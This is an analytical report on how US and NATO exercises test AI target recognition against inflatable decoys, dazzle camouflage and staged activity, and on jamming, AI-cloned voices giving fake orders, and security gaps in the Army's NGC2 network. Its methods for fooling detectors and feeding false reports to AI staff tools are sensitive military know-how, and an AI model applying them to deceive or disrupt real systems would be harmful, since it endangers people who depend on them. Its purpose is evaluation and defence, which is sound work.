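The exercise could not show whether the software can tell a decoy from a tank. The algorithm marked an inflatable object as a tank, and everyone counted that as a success, but in a decoy test it would have been an error. It would be unfair to blame the software, since its users wanted it to find the inflatable. Telling the two apart may also have been close to impossible, because the sharpest commercial satellite images had pixels about 30 centimeters across, and the hull of a real tank would have covered only roughly 26 by 12 of them. One accepted decoy is also very weak evidence about how often the software accepts decoys. By the same reasoning as for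 the eight Marines, it is compatible with a true acceptance rate as low as 5%.

An invented example shows why the missing test matters. A range holds 50 real vehicles and 50 decoys. The detector has a recall of 0.85, so on average it reports 42.5 of the vehicles, and it also reports 5 other objects such as sheds. If *a* is its decoy acceptance rate, then

precision = 42.5 / (42.5 + 50*a* + 5)

| Decoys accepted | Decoys reported | All reports | Precision |
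| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.5 | 50 | 85% |
| 20% | 10 | 57.5 | 74% |
| 40% | 20 | 67.5 | 63% |
| 70% | 35 | 82.5 | 52% |
| 85% | 42.5 | 90 | 47% |

In the last row, the detector accepts decoys as often as real vehicles, so it can't distinguish them. At 70% it is only slightly better. A commander who fired one missile at each report would waste nearly half the missiles, compared with 15% if the detector accepted only one decoy in twenty.

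On a range without decoys, these detectors would all have the same scores: a recall of 85% and a precision of 89% (42.5 out of 47.5). Counting more vehicles or moving the data faster would not help testers tell the good detector from the bad one.

A small test could distinguish a detector that rarely accepts decoys from one that usually does. The corps could set out ten decoys among its real vehicles, or borrow them from an opposing force that already uses them, and fail any detector that accepted four or more as real. A detector with a true acceptance rate of 5% would fail about one time in a thousand, and one with a rate of 70% would pass about one time in a hundred. The decoys would have to be of several makes, because a detector that accepts one inflatable tank will probably accept nine more from the same factory.

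## Force-on-force exercises: decoys, camouflage and false signals

In late August 2026, the opposing force at the US Army's training center in Hohenfels, Germany, put out inflatable vehicles to distract the drones of a visiting brigade, the 173rd Airborne, according to the drone blog DroneXL. The exercise, Saber Junction 26, had decoys and an enemy with a reason to use them well, both of which Scarlet Dragon lacked. Nobody has published how many of the inflatables the brigade's drones or their crews misidentified as real vehicles.

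That gap is typical of force-on-force exercises, in which two units fight each other with simulated weapons. Deception is common in these exercises and commanders like to talk about it, but in the successes they have made public, soldiers mostly fooled other soldiers. The visiting unit usually fooled the opposing force.

### What a decoy has to match

Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, explains how the opposing force at Fort Irwin, California, hunts for a command post. Dolan is an Army captain who trains visiting battalions' intelligence staff there. The hunt has three steps:

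1. Radio receivers pick up the post's transmissions. Each receiver measures the direction a signal comes from, and the lines from two or more receivers cross near the transmitter.
2. A drone flies to that spot and looks with its cameras. It stays only long enough to confirm the target, because it has other places to check.
3. A targeting cell refines the location and passes it to the artillery.

In current wars, shells can land on the source of a signal eight minutes after it is detected, according to an Army guide quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools*.

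A decoy command post has to pass every check the enemy makes. Dolan recommends building one largely from broken equipment:

| Sensor | What gives away a real command post | What the decoy needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio direction finder | Traffic from voice radios, and from vehicle trackers that keep reporting their positions | Working radios and trackers |
| Color camera | Trucks, tents, antennas, generators | Trucks, damaged tents, broken antennas, a mock generator on a trailer |
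| Thermal camera | Warm engines and generator exhaust | Exhaust piped from a running vehicle through the mock generator |

Dolan says an enemy can detect the trackers, though soldiers commonly assume their signals are too weak. He also describes a cable that lets the decoy rebroadcast the real post's radio traffic, so that the decoy sounds busy while the real post can transmit at low power. The decoy's crew can sit several hundred meters away and work its radios by wire. The real post also has to stop looking and sounding like a post, or the enemy will find both it and the decoy.

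A mismatch between sensors can expose a decoy. An inflatable howitzer may look real on a color camera, but without a heat source it will look wrong on a thermal camera if the enemy expects a gun that has just fired. *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Second World War and Gulf War cases to argue that deception works best when dummy equipment, false signals, sounds and behavior support each other.

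Suppose a decoy passes as real on radio receivers 80% of the time, on a color camera 70% and on a thermal camera 60%. An enemy who fires on a radio signal alone will fire at 80% of the decoys. If the enemy waits for all three sensors to agree, and their errors are independent, the figure falls to 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 34%.

Waiting for the sensors to agree also makes the enemy miss real targets. If the same three sensors recognize a real command post 90%, 90% and 80% of the time, only 65% of real posts pass all three checks. A real post that turns off its radios may fail the first check. The same trade-off applies to an AI that combines sensors, so testers should measure how often it recognizes real targets as well as how often it rejects decoys.

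How a decoy behaves over time also matters. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defense officers supporting Ukraine, describe Ukrainian decoys of the Patriot air defense system in an article for the Modern War Institute. A team stays near each decoy to move the fake radar and launchers. After a strike, people attend to the wreckage, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit something real.

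The longer the enemy watches, the more of this staged activity a decoy needs. A tent that nobody enters could pass as real during one short drone visit, but would be less likely to do so over five visits in two days. To detect that the tent is unused, software would have to compare images over time rather than judge each one separately.

### The training centers

The Army has four Combat Training Centers, each with its own opposing force, according to White's *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (2026). A visiting brigade usually fights at a center for 14 days.

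- The National Training Center at Fort Irwin is a stretch of the Mojave Desert larger than Rhode Island. Its opposing force is the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, or Blackhorse.
- The Joint Readiness Training Center is at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which was called Fort Johnson in 2024. Visiting units fight an infantry battalion nicknamed Geronimo.
- The Joint Multinational Readiness Center at Hohenfels has dense forest and steep hills. Its opposing force is the 1st Battalion, 4th Infantry Regiment.
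- The Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center has its headquarters in Hawaii and a major training area in Alaska.

These opposing forces get far more practice than the visiting units. In *‘California jammin’* (2026), an officer in Blackhorse told Breaking Defense that he had averaged eight to ten simulated battles a year for seven years. The regiment also jams radios and sends fake orders, but only its decoys and camouflage test visual detection.

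Drones have multiplied at the centers. Brigadier General Terry Tillis, who leads the Army's training command in Germany, told White that the number of drones in an exercise at Hohenfels had risen from about 400 to almost 2,000 in a year. More drones mean many more chances to see a decoy, but also far more video than people can watch, which makes it more tempting to let software search it first.

Opposing forces use vehicles disguised as enemy ones. The Army planned to modify Bradley fighting vehicles to copy enemy vehicles' visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures, C4ISRNET reported. The disguises give soldiers good practice but complicate tests of AI. A detector trained on photographs of Russian vehicles may miss a Bradley disguised as one, and a detector trained at Fort Irwin may learn to recognize the disguise rather than the real vehicle.

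### Scoring a hit

Soldiers at the centers mostly use lasers to simulate fire. In the system known as MILES, a weapon fires a beam, and sensors on a vest or vehicle register the hit. *Integrating New Engagement Types in Live Training Exercises* (Bahbaz, LeDuc and Kent, 2023) notes that MILES ignores a round's trajectory, speed and range, and that thick vegetation, heavy rain or dust can stop the beam. The paper cites a 2020 estimate that MILES poorly replicates 40% of US capabilities.

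Thick branches make a tank harder to see, but they can also block the laser used to simulate gunfire. A real shell might go straight through them. If testers judge camouflage by how many vehicles survive, they will credit it for blocking the laser as well as for hiding the vehicle.

Simulated artillery has no laser beam to register hits, so exercise controllers calculate centrally where shells land and tell the affected soldiers about the damage. Bahbaz and colleagues add that markers warn soldiers of incoming fire, so they move away, which they couldn't do in a war.

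Drones have also been hard to score. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems (C-UAS) Training and Implementation at the National Training Center* explains that drones at Fort Irwin were not connected to MILES. When a unit tried to shoot one down, an observer had to be present to collect the details and send them to headquarters for a ruling. The drone presumably often kept filming in the meantime.

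All these methods record shots and losses. If a drone crew studies an inflatable tank for ten minutes and then moves on, the deception has worked, but the score does not include it.

### Who fooled whom

In the exercises below, only the deceptions that ended in gunfire produced a public result.

| Exercise | Who used the fakes | Published result | AI reported on the receiving side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
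| Fort Polk, August 2024 | Visiting brigade: cheap radio emitters | Opposing force spent about half its artillery on decoys in one instance | No |
| Fort Irwin, 2024 | Visiting brigade: recordings of its command posts' signals | Opposing force attacked a false command post | No |
| Hohenfels, January 2025 | Visiting brigade: emitters beside inflatable howitzers | Opposing force fired at decoys three times | No |
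| Resolute Hunter 26-1, November 2025 | Exercise staff: mock-up air defense systems | None | No |
| Hawaii, November 2025 | Opposing force: plywood tanks on trucks | None | No |
| Saber Junction, August–September 2026 | Opposing force: inflatable vehicles | None | No |

The Fort Polk decoys were $30 hobbyist circuit boards. The 2nd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division brought 250 of them and gave them names such as "command post laptop", Air Force Times (2024) reported. In one fight, the decoys made one maneuvering battalion look like two. The real battalion kept its transmitters off, according to DefenseScoop's *Cheap electronic decoys providing Army units more flexibility and options on battlefield*.

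The brigade got the idea partly from its opponent, Geronimo, which had already built a $75 device that imitated a command post's signals. The Army's chief of staff praised the device in Defense One's *How one Army unit uses cheap drones and ChatGPT to train others* (2024).

Colonel James Stultz, who commanded the brigade, said the enemy fired 50% of its artillery at dirt. That would be an excellent result, but according to DefenseScoop it happened once, and neither article gives the number of rounds. Captain Charles O'Hagan told Task and Purpose that he considered the ruse a success because the opposing force had used reconnaissance and artillery on the decoys. That is the right test, and Dolan also argues for judging deception by what the enemy does. But the enemy's own records would be better evidence than the deceiver's account, and Geronimo's have not appeared.

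The same decoys would probably have failed at the Hohenfels training center in Germany. Geronimo fired on a radio signal alone, but the opposing force at Hohenfels usually sent a drone or a scout to look first, according to the DefenseScoop article on deception tools. The 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division knew this when it visited in January 2025, so it put inflatable howitzers next to its emitters.

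In this case, the visiting brigade deceived the opposing force with decoy guns and faked radio signals. The brigade's commander, Colonel Josh Glonek, described the deception in an interview quoted in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*. The opposing force detected the signals, used a drone or scout to confirm the target, and fired at the decoys on three occasions. The brigade's radars tracked the incoming rounds back to the opposing force's real guns, which the brigade then destroyed in simulation.

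So people who went to check an inflatable gun accepted it as real at least three times. Glonek didn't say how many times they checked one and rejected it. They could have been fooled in three checks out of four or three out of forty, so we can't tell whether visual confirmation is nearly worthless against these inflatables or works quite well.

The case is still a warning for aided target recognition. If software labels an inflatable decoy as a howitzer, an operator who would have made the same mistake won't correct it.

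At Fort Irwin, the 1st Armored Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division recorded its command posts' emissions and played them back from other places. The opposing force attacked a false post and exposed its own position. Colonel Jim Armstrong told reporters that enemy fire never forced him to move his real command post. The decoys may explain this, but so might good hiding places or an opponent with other priorities.

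The Hawaii and Nevada fakes had a different purpose, which was to simulate enemy equipment for troops in training. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses plywood tank decoys in Hawaii* describes plywood silhouettes mounted on Humvees and pickup trucks, which let the 25th Infantry Division face enemy "tanks" without the cost of shipping real ones across the ocean. Army Recognition's *U.S. Marines Train Against S-300 and HQ-9 Style Air Defense Decoys* reports that Marines of the 1st Radio Battalion trained against full-size imitations of Russian S-300 and Chinese HQ-9 air defense systems at Naval Air Station Fallon in Nevada.

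These were all stand-ins for real enemy equipment, although Army Recognition calls them decoys. A soldier who reported a plywood tank as a tank was correct. As with Scarlet Dragon's inflatable tank, an AI that identified it as a fake would have been wrong under the rules of the exercise. Before testers can count errors, they have to decide whether each fake stands in for real equipment or is a decoy that the AI should recognize as fake.

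Saber Junction is the only case in the table where an opposing force set out true decoys against a visiting unit's sensors. Anthony Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said roughly half of the 173rd's engagements began with drone contact, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills to teach the latest* (2026). This shows how heavily the brigade depended on drones, but not how often those drones found an inflatable decoy.

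### Exercises with AI in the chain

In the best American example, from an August 2024 rotation at Fort Polk, the AI reportedly identified vehicles despite their camouflage. The 101st used Shrike, an Army-made app that runs on a small circuit board attached to a drone. Soldiers first flew the drone over the opposing force's motor pool to scan its vehicles. Major General Brett Sylvia, the division's commander, told Air Force Times that on later flights Shrike could identify a vehicle under a net from an exposed wheel, bumper or piece of windshield. Shrike then drafted a request for artillery fire, which a soldier approved or rejected.

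Vehicles under nets are hard to detect, so the result is impressive if the description is accurate. But Sylvia did not say how many vehicles Shrike missed or how many bushes it mistook for trucks. The first flight also showed the software the same vehicles it would later have to find, which is close to what machine learning calls training on the test set. A fairer test would have compared how well Shrike found the scanned vehicles and ones it had never seen, under the same nets.

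No one reported showing Shrike a decoy either. Sylvia said soldiers could identify a target and get rounds on it in under a minute, compared with an Army standard of five to eight minutes. That leaves less time in which someone might notice that a target is a decoy. A division spokesperson told DefenseScoop that when electronic sensors detect something, the division can verify it with drones, other signal collection, and AI and human analysis before shooting. AI would then help guard against decoys, but the division has not released results for that either.

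More than 8,500 soldiers took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in July 2026, with nearly 100 technologies, against an opposing force known as Blackhorse. Soldiers told DefenseScoop (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026) that they mostly identified targets themselves from the drones' video and thermal feeds. Some drones could track a target automatically, but the soldiers decided what it was, so the exercise seems a less promising place to find AI detection under attack than it first did.

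The Army's evaluators there matched soldiers' complaints with digital logs to learn why something went wrong. That method could show whether a decoy fooled the software, the operator or both. But the evaluators focused on the Army's new command network and had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked.

The clearest public account of AI-assisted targeting mistaking decoys for real targets in an exercise is Chinese and appears in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). No comparable American account seems to be public, and figures for how often the software accepted decoys as real in any force-on-force exercise would be even rarer. Security is part of the reason, which a spokesperson for the 3rd Infantry Division cited when declining to describe its deception equipment. The Defense One article recommends putting real and fake targets in every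 major US exercise, which would help only if someone also recorded which ones the software reported.

### What a live opponent adds

A losing opponent will change its methods. Captain Allan Watson's company faced Ukrainian drone crews at Hohenfels in April 2026, during the exercise Combined Resolve. Watson writes in Task and Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened* that his soldiers adapted within hours. They spread out, hid their Bradleys deep in the trees and studied how they looked from above. Later, they left the roads they expected the drones to watch and drove across 40-degree slopes.

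The drones still found them, but by the second day a detector tested only on vehicles beside roads would have faced conditions it hadn't been tested on. A commander can also attack the people who run the sensors. Watson noticed that the drones disappeared when his company targeted their crews.

Exercises also add heat, dirt and fatigue. At Fort Irwin in July 2026, soldiers had to wipe fine dust off drone lenses. Some drones overheated, and jamming disrupted the video until the soldiers flew the drones higher. On the first day, scouts tried to carry 11 batteries to an observation post and arrived exhausted, so they settled on two. With fewer batteries, an operator has less time to look again at a suspicious truck.

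This realism makes failures harder to explain. The division kept drone makers out of the training area so that its soldiers would fight without contractors' help. The companies then struggled to tell operator error from faulty equipment. One of them, Teledyne FLIR Defense, also complained that it got very little time to train the soldiers. If a drone crew in such an exercise misses a hidden vehicle, the cause could be the camouflage, the software, the heat or a soldier who has barely used the controller.

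### What distorts the results

Safety rules limit how people use sensors. German airspace restrictions used to limit the number of drones at Hohenfels, White reports. At Fort Irwin, soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and had only short windows to fly, so they often kept their drones close. One infantryman had flown his drone less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles. Decoys are easier to recognize at short range, so such flights could make both the operator and the software seem better at recognizing them than they would be in combat.

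The opposing force also knows the ground. Watson's company entered a training area of 14 by 27 kilometers through its only gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead. A resident force knows where visitors tend to hide, and a detector trained on footage from earlier rotations would have a similar advantage.

Casualties in force-on-force exercises return to the fight. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on Combined Resolve, describes losses so high that the exercise needed continual "respawns". Watson disputes the Journal's description of the exercise as a drubbing, although he agrees that his company lost tanks and Bradleys. The two accounts are compatible, since a unit can lose heavily and still learn a lot, which is the purpose of training. But because the same tank can be killed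 more than once, the number of kills is a poor measure of how many tanks a brigade would lose in a war.

Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 soldiers from 12 NATO countries, shows how scoring rules can shape a headline. In half a day, a team of about ten drone operators simulated the destruction of 17 armored vehicles and made about 30 further strikes, according to Defence24's *Two battalions “destroyed”?*. The exercise's assessment was that two battalions could no longer fight.

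The controllers treated simulated drone hits as successful. Real drones can lose their signal, miss, or hit armor without destroying the vehicle. If each of the 17 vehicles took one hit, and a real hit had a 30% chance of destroying it, the expected number of kills would be about five. The 30% is invented, but any figure well below 100% would put the expected number well below 17.

Hedgehog is better evidence about detection than about destruction. More than 30 drones flew over less than 10 square kilometers and found many vehicles. But the units had moved without adequate concealment and left equipment in the open, so the result doesn't show how well camouflage would have worked. The Ukrainians used Delta, a battlefield management system that analyzes targets and coordinates strikes, but Defence24 doesn't credit AI with finding any of the vehicles.

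### Are cheap decoys enough against automated recognition?

Writers on military deception largely agree that armies need more of it. Soldiers can rarely hide from drones for long, and a Small Wars Journal article (2026) argues that small units must deceive the enemy when concealment fails. Writers disagree more about how good a decoy must be to fool software.

Alexander and Burlison think medium-quality decoys are good enough, even against weapons that recognize targets automatically. Jamming and air defenses force both sides in Ukraine to rely on cheap drones with poor video, and at that resolution painted wood can pass for a Patriot launcher. They expect jamming and limited processing power to hamper better-equipped enemies too. A decoy also only has to fool the enemy until the strike, which gives the real battery time to move.

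As evidence, they point out that Russia had claimed up to ten destroyed Patriot systems by late 2025, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries and was still using them. This suggests that some of the claimed kills were decoys. But Russia may also have exaggerated or counted a single launcher as a system. People probably approved most of those strikes, so the claims are weak evidence about automated recognition.

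Cost is a stronger argument for decoys. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones that carry a lens to make them look like armed ones on radar. They cost less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $10,000 for the decoy and $500,000 for the missile, the attacker breaks even when one decoy in fifty draws a missile. The defender would spend more than the attacker even with a detector that mistook only 5% of decoys for armed drones. Ukraine's response includes interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, which gives the defender the cost advantage.

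Maurin, who served with Ukrainian forces and founded a company that makes decoys, has reason to be optimistic about them but is careful in his claims about AI. He wants deception to target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but says that its effect on classifiers is something he proposes and has not observed. He expects a new decoy to have a brief advantage, because a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. He also hypothesizes that even a decoy the software rejects might use up processing capacity or an analyst's attention.

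In 2026, Russian vehicles in Ukraine began appearing with bold stripes, apparently to confuse AI-guided drones. Todd Humphreys explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images used to train the drone's classifier. He adds that any one paint job would work only for a short time, but developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the classifier.

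Cheap decoys are therefore probably good enough to fool a detector in a first encounter, but it is harder to know how long the advantage lasts. In a war, the side using the detector has to collect images and find out which targets were fake, often after wasting a missile on them. That delay favors an opponent who can change decoys quickly. In an exercise, the opposing force can hand over a list of its decoys, so the detector's operators could retrain it much faster than in combat.

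American units rarely practice either side of this contest. According to research quoted in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, many units in the late 1980s left their inflatable tanks sealed in the supply room so that no parts would go missing. Alexander and Burlison complain that a Patriot battery still has no decoys of its own and in practice needs a division or corps commander's approval to use any.

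In a single rotation, a training center could measure how long a decoy keeps fooling a detector. Suppose the opposing force sets out 20 decoys on day two, and the detector accepts 12 of them as real. The developers retrain it on those images. On day ten, the opposing force sets out 20 more decoys of the same make and 20 of a new one. If the detector accepts 2 of the old make and 12 of the new, the retraining has taught it little beyond how to recognize the old make. The testers would also have to measure recall again, because a detector can reject more decoys by rejecting more of everything, including real targets.

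## Attacks on command networks and AI staff tools in exercises

A commander can get a wrong picture of the battle even when a drone's detector labels every truck correctly. The detection travels by radio to a command post, where other software combines it with reports from many sources. Armies now also use AI there to sort the reports, suggest targets and plan supplies. An enemy can attack that part of the system without coming into a camera's view.

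### Cut, late and false inputs

Suppose a brigade's software plots reports of friendly and enemy positions on a shared map, and an AI tool uses the same reports to suggest where to send a company.

If a jammer cuts off a unit's reports, the unit's symbol stops moving on the map, as it would if the unit had halted. Unless the designers made the AI staff tool check the age of each report, it will keep basing its suggestions on the last position it received.

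Delay is harder to notice because the symbols on the map keep moving. A column driving at 30 kilometers an hour covers 2.5 kilometers in five minutes, so artillery aimed at where it was five minutes ago would miss. If two drones report the same column and only one report is late, the map may show two columns.

An enemy who has stolen a login, taken over a radio or imitated a commander can send the tool false reports, and the tool may treat them like any other report.

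In all three cases the model may be working exactly as its designers intended. Unlike an adversarial patch, which exploits what a particular model has learned, a jammer works just as well against a network with no AI in it. Retraining the model would do little to help, so the remedies are mostly better radios, time stamps and checks on who sent a message. The damage also spreads further than a decoy's, because a false report on a shared map reaches every headquarters that uses the map, while a decoy fools only the drones that fly over it.

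AI can make missing data harder to see. An officer who expects thirteen reports and gets twelve may ask about the missing one. An officer who reads only an AI summary may not know to ask, because a summary of twelve reports can look as complete as a summary of thirteen.

### Jamming and fake orders at Fort Irwin

In February 2026, officers from Blackhorse, the resident opposing force at the National Training Center, told Breaking Defense how they attack visiting brigades' networks. Their equipment ranges from backpack jammers to copies of high-powered Russian systems, but they admitted that they cannot completely shut down a visitor's communications. A new satellite link for battalion headquarters and above is especially hard to jam. Smaller units can switch to backups, since Army doctrine calls for four layers: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. (The Army abbreviates this as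 PACE, which has nothing to do with DARPA's list of attack types.)

Soldiers who lose a digital map with nearly live positions may have to fall back on noisy voice radio or text chat, which carry less information. Captain Jonathan Maher, a former deputy commander of the squadron that runs most of the jammers, said messages between higher and lower units then take longer and the visitors react more slowly. Captain Ethan Christensen, who used to command the squadron, said success generally meant getting the visitors to commit "combat power in a piecemeal fashion". The opposing force can then defeat them one unit at a time.

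A tester who checked only whether messages got through would miss this effect. But the officers didn't say how long the delays were, or how often visiting brigades attack piecemeal when they aren't being jammed. Inexperienced brigades probably do that fairly often.

Blackhorse also looks for the frequencies that visitors use to control their drones and watches the drones' video. Inexperienced operators leave their own GPS coordinates on the display, and Blackhorse uses those coordinates to direct a simulated strike. The video can reveal the operator's location even if any AI on the drone finds targets perfectly.

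The attackers use generative AI. Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, said his soldiers had successfully tested AI-generated memes, written orders and imitated voices. They train the voice software on online videos of the visiting commanders' speeches and ceremonies, then use it to give fake orders. Black did not say how many soldiers obeyed a fake order, so "successfully" could mean that units changed their plans or only that the voice sounded right.

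This attack targets people, so a brigade without any AI would be just as exposed. The usual defense is to call the commander back on another channel. Jamming makes that harder, so the two attacks probably work better together.

Black's remedy is practice. His regiment, Blackhorse, has the same digital maps as the rest of the Army, but it constantly sends information through several layers of its communications plan, and junior commanders decide for themselves when to switch between layers. This seems to work for Blackhorse, but most brigades can't train that much.

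### The 2025 security memo

The Army's new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), combines radio and satellite links, computers, a shared data layer and the applications that soldiers use. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) lists more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Lattice, a software platform from the defense company Anduril. *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026) describes AI models and outside companies' apps as add-ons to the data layer. Tom Keane, an Anduril executive, told The Washington Times (2026) that the AI is there to make sense of all the data and "surface the most relevant information".

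An early prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system had serious security problems. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing it, called for treating it as "very high risk" in an internal memo dated September 5, 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

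| Problem in the memo | What the Army or Anduril said later |
| --- | --- |
| Any authorized user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance | Anduril's founder said the company had turned on Lattice features missing from the first prototype |
| The system kept no log of users' actions | The same general reply. In 2026 an officer said monitoring tools had caught one application behaving oddly |
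| Outside companies' applications ran without an Army security assessment | In 2026 an official said every application now gets code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review |
| One application had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others had over 200 each still to assess | Only a general statement that the Army had sorted the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place |

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, also accused the leakers of bad faith, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). But by saying that Lattice already had the missing features, he conceded that the prototype ran without them. Palantir, which supplied part of the system, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even if the network around it was insecure.

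Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the review had helped the Army find and mitigate vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) is a stronger claim in its headline than Garciga's statement, since a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing it. The explanations are plausible for an early prototype, but no follow-up assessment seems to be public.

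None of the disclosed problems concerns an AI model, and the memo came from a security review, not a red team that had broken in. The problems would still matter for any AI that used the data, because an intruder with access to everything could plant false reports, and without logs the staff would struggle to work out which ones to delete.

Weak security in new military systems also long predates NGC2. In 2018 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that operational tests routinely exposed mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development. Some program officials had dismissed the results as unrealistic. The Army responded better to Chiulli, because it accepted the findings.

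### Ivy Mass

Two earlier tests of NGC2 had gone well. Keane said the Army disconnected a rocket artillery company from its headquarters and told it to carry out a fire mission with the data it had, which it did by sharing data internally. Shawn Scott, a cavalry squadron commander, described losing the division's cloud under simulated jamming. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* quotes him as saying the squadron could still track the battle, and that its data merged "seamlessly" with the division's once the link returned.

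Both tests cut the connection completely. Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado in April and May 2026, suggests that a poor connection can do more harm than no connection.

The attackers at Ivy Mass, which simulated a war with China, had far more equipment than usual. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*, by a reporter who spent time with the red cell, lists 11 cyber red teams, a dozen high-powered jammers and devices that imitated the loss of GPS. One jammer, the trailer-mounted MAMBA-E, had never appeared in an exercise before. In many exercises, planners only tell a unit that the enemy is jamming it, but at Ivy Mass the soldiers' equipment actually lost service, although domestic rules prohibited real GPS jamming.

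The opposing force, commanded by Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, had great success when it weakened a signal instead of blocking it. When soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division knew they were facing a jammer, they switched on their sensing gear and looked for it. When the network was merely slow, they assumed their own equipment was at fault and spent their time troubleshooting. Brasher's team also jammed at random intervals to add to the confusion.

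This is the most useful finding from the exercise, though it concerns radios and people rather than AI, and it rests on the attackers' account. Brasher didn't say how many times his team tried partial jamming or how often it worked, and he admitted that his soldiers had only moderately more experience than the soldiers they attacked. The 11 cyber teams looked for gaps in the network and tried tricks with Wi-Fi passwords, but the Army has not disclosed whether any got in.

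A separate team from the Army's C5ISR Center, a laboratory for communications and sensors, ran vulnerability assessments of NGC2. It used a small box that plugs into the cable of a vehicle's communications system and disrupts the traffic passing through. Feeney (2026) explains in *Emulating the invisible threat* that the box imitates jamming of satellite and cellular links without transmitting anything, so the team doesn't disturb civilian networks. The box can also repeat exactly the same disruption, which is difficult with a real jammer in the field.

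The center did not publish how often the network failed. The only comparison it gave was that reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. Soldiers may have become better at recognizing interference, or there may just have been far more of it.

The box may also have made jamming harder to recognize. Because it transmits nothing, a crew that switched on its sensing gear would find no jammer and could reasonably blame the equipment. Brasher's team also used real jammers, but the public accounts don't separate the two kinds of disruption. Some crews couldn't have been sure even when facing a real jammer, because the backpack equipment could not assess some of the higher frequencies without help from the division, according to an electronic warfare technician.

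### A jammer or a bad connection?

The Army wants software that can tell users whether a system is merely down or an enemy is disrupting it. Breaking Defense reports that developers are working on NGC2 algorithms to do this by looking for patterns in the network. Pomerleau (2018), in *Here's why the Army needs resilient communications*, had already reported a call for alerts that would tell units when they were under electronic attack.

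Software could detect jamming better than a crew, as an invented example shows. Suppose a vehicle normally loses 10% of its messages, and a weak jammer raises that to 25%. Of 20 messages, the crew will lose two on average without the jammer and five with it. If the crew treats five or more losses as a sign of jamming, it will raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and miss the jammer about 41% of the time.

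Software that pools 200 messages from ten vehicles can set its alarm threshold at 35 lost messages. It then raises a false alarm about one time in 1,000 and misses the jammer less than 1% of the time.

These figures are based on the assumption that each message is lost independently. A storm or a faulty satellite would affect all ten vehicles at once, so a high count shows only that something is wrong with the network. To attribute the losses to an enemy, the software would need other evidence, such as losses on only one frequency or on one side of a hill. An enemy who learned the threshold could also keep losses just below it.

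The C5ISR Center's box would be good for testing such software because the testers know when they started each disruption. They could mix imitated jamming with ordinary faults and count how often the software, or a crew without it, told the two apart. Nobody has published such a test.

Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, doubts that technology will be enough. He told Breaking Defense that much of the answer is tactics, such as moving to higher ground when soldiers sense interference.

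### Project Convergence Capstone 6

Ellis took his division to Fort Irwin in July 2026 for nine days of continuous fighting. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the event, said the Army "began to turn the dials up" as the division advanced (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026).

Blackhorse supplied the live enemy, and jamming disrupted some drone video. A simulation team of more than 100 people across the United States added simulated units, including more enemy forces and the friendly units neighboring the division. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the team, explained in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) that the simulation mainly produces messages. The team can increase this traffic until it matches what a full-sized force would produce.

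The simulated part was therefore mostly a load test. This is useful because a crowded network delays messages much as a weak jammer does, but it doesn't show how NGC2 handles messages that an enemy has forged. Timm hoped to have a better model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, by the next experiment.

Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, reports semi-frequent connection problems, overheated hardware and applications that didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The public accounts don't show how many of the lost connections were due to heat, jamming, traffic or faulty software. Crews at Ivy Mass faced the same problem of telling these causes apart.

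Other soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. An executive at one of the contractors had said in the spring that the new software was "literally replacing whiteboards". Keeping the whiteboards was wise, because they still work when the network is down and people don't assume they are up to date.

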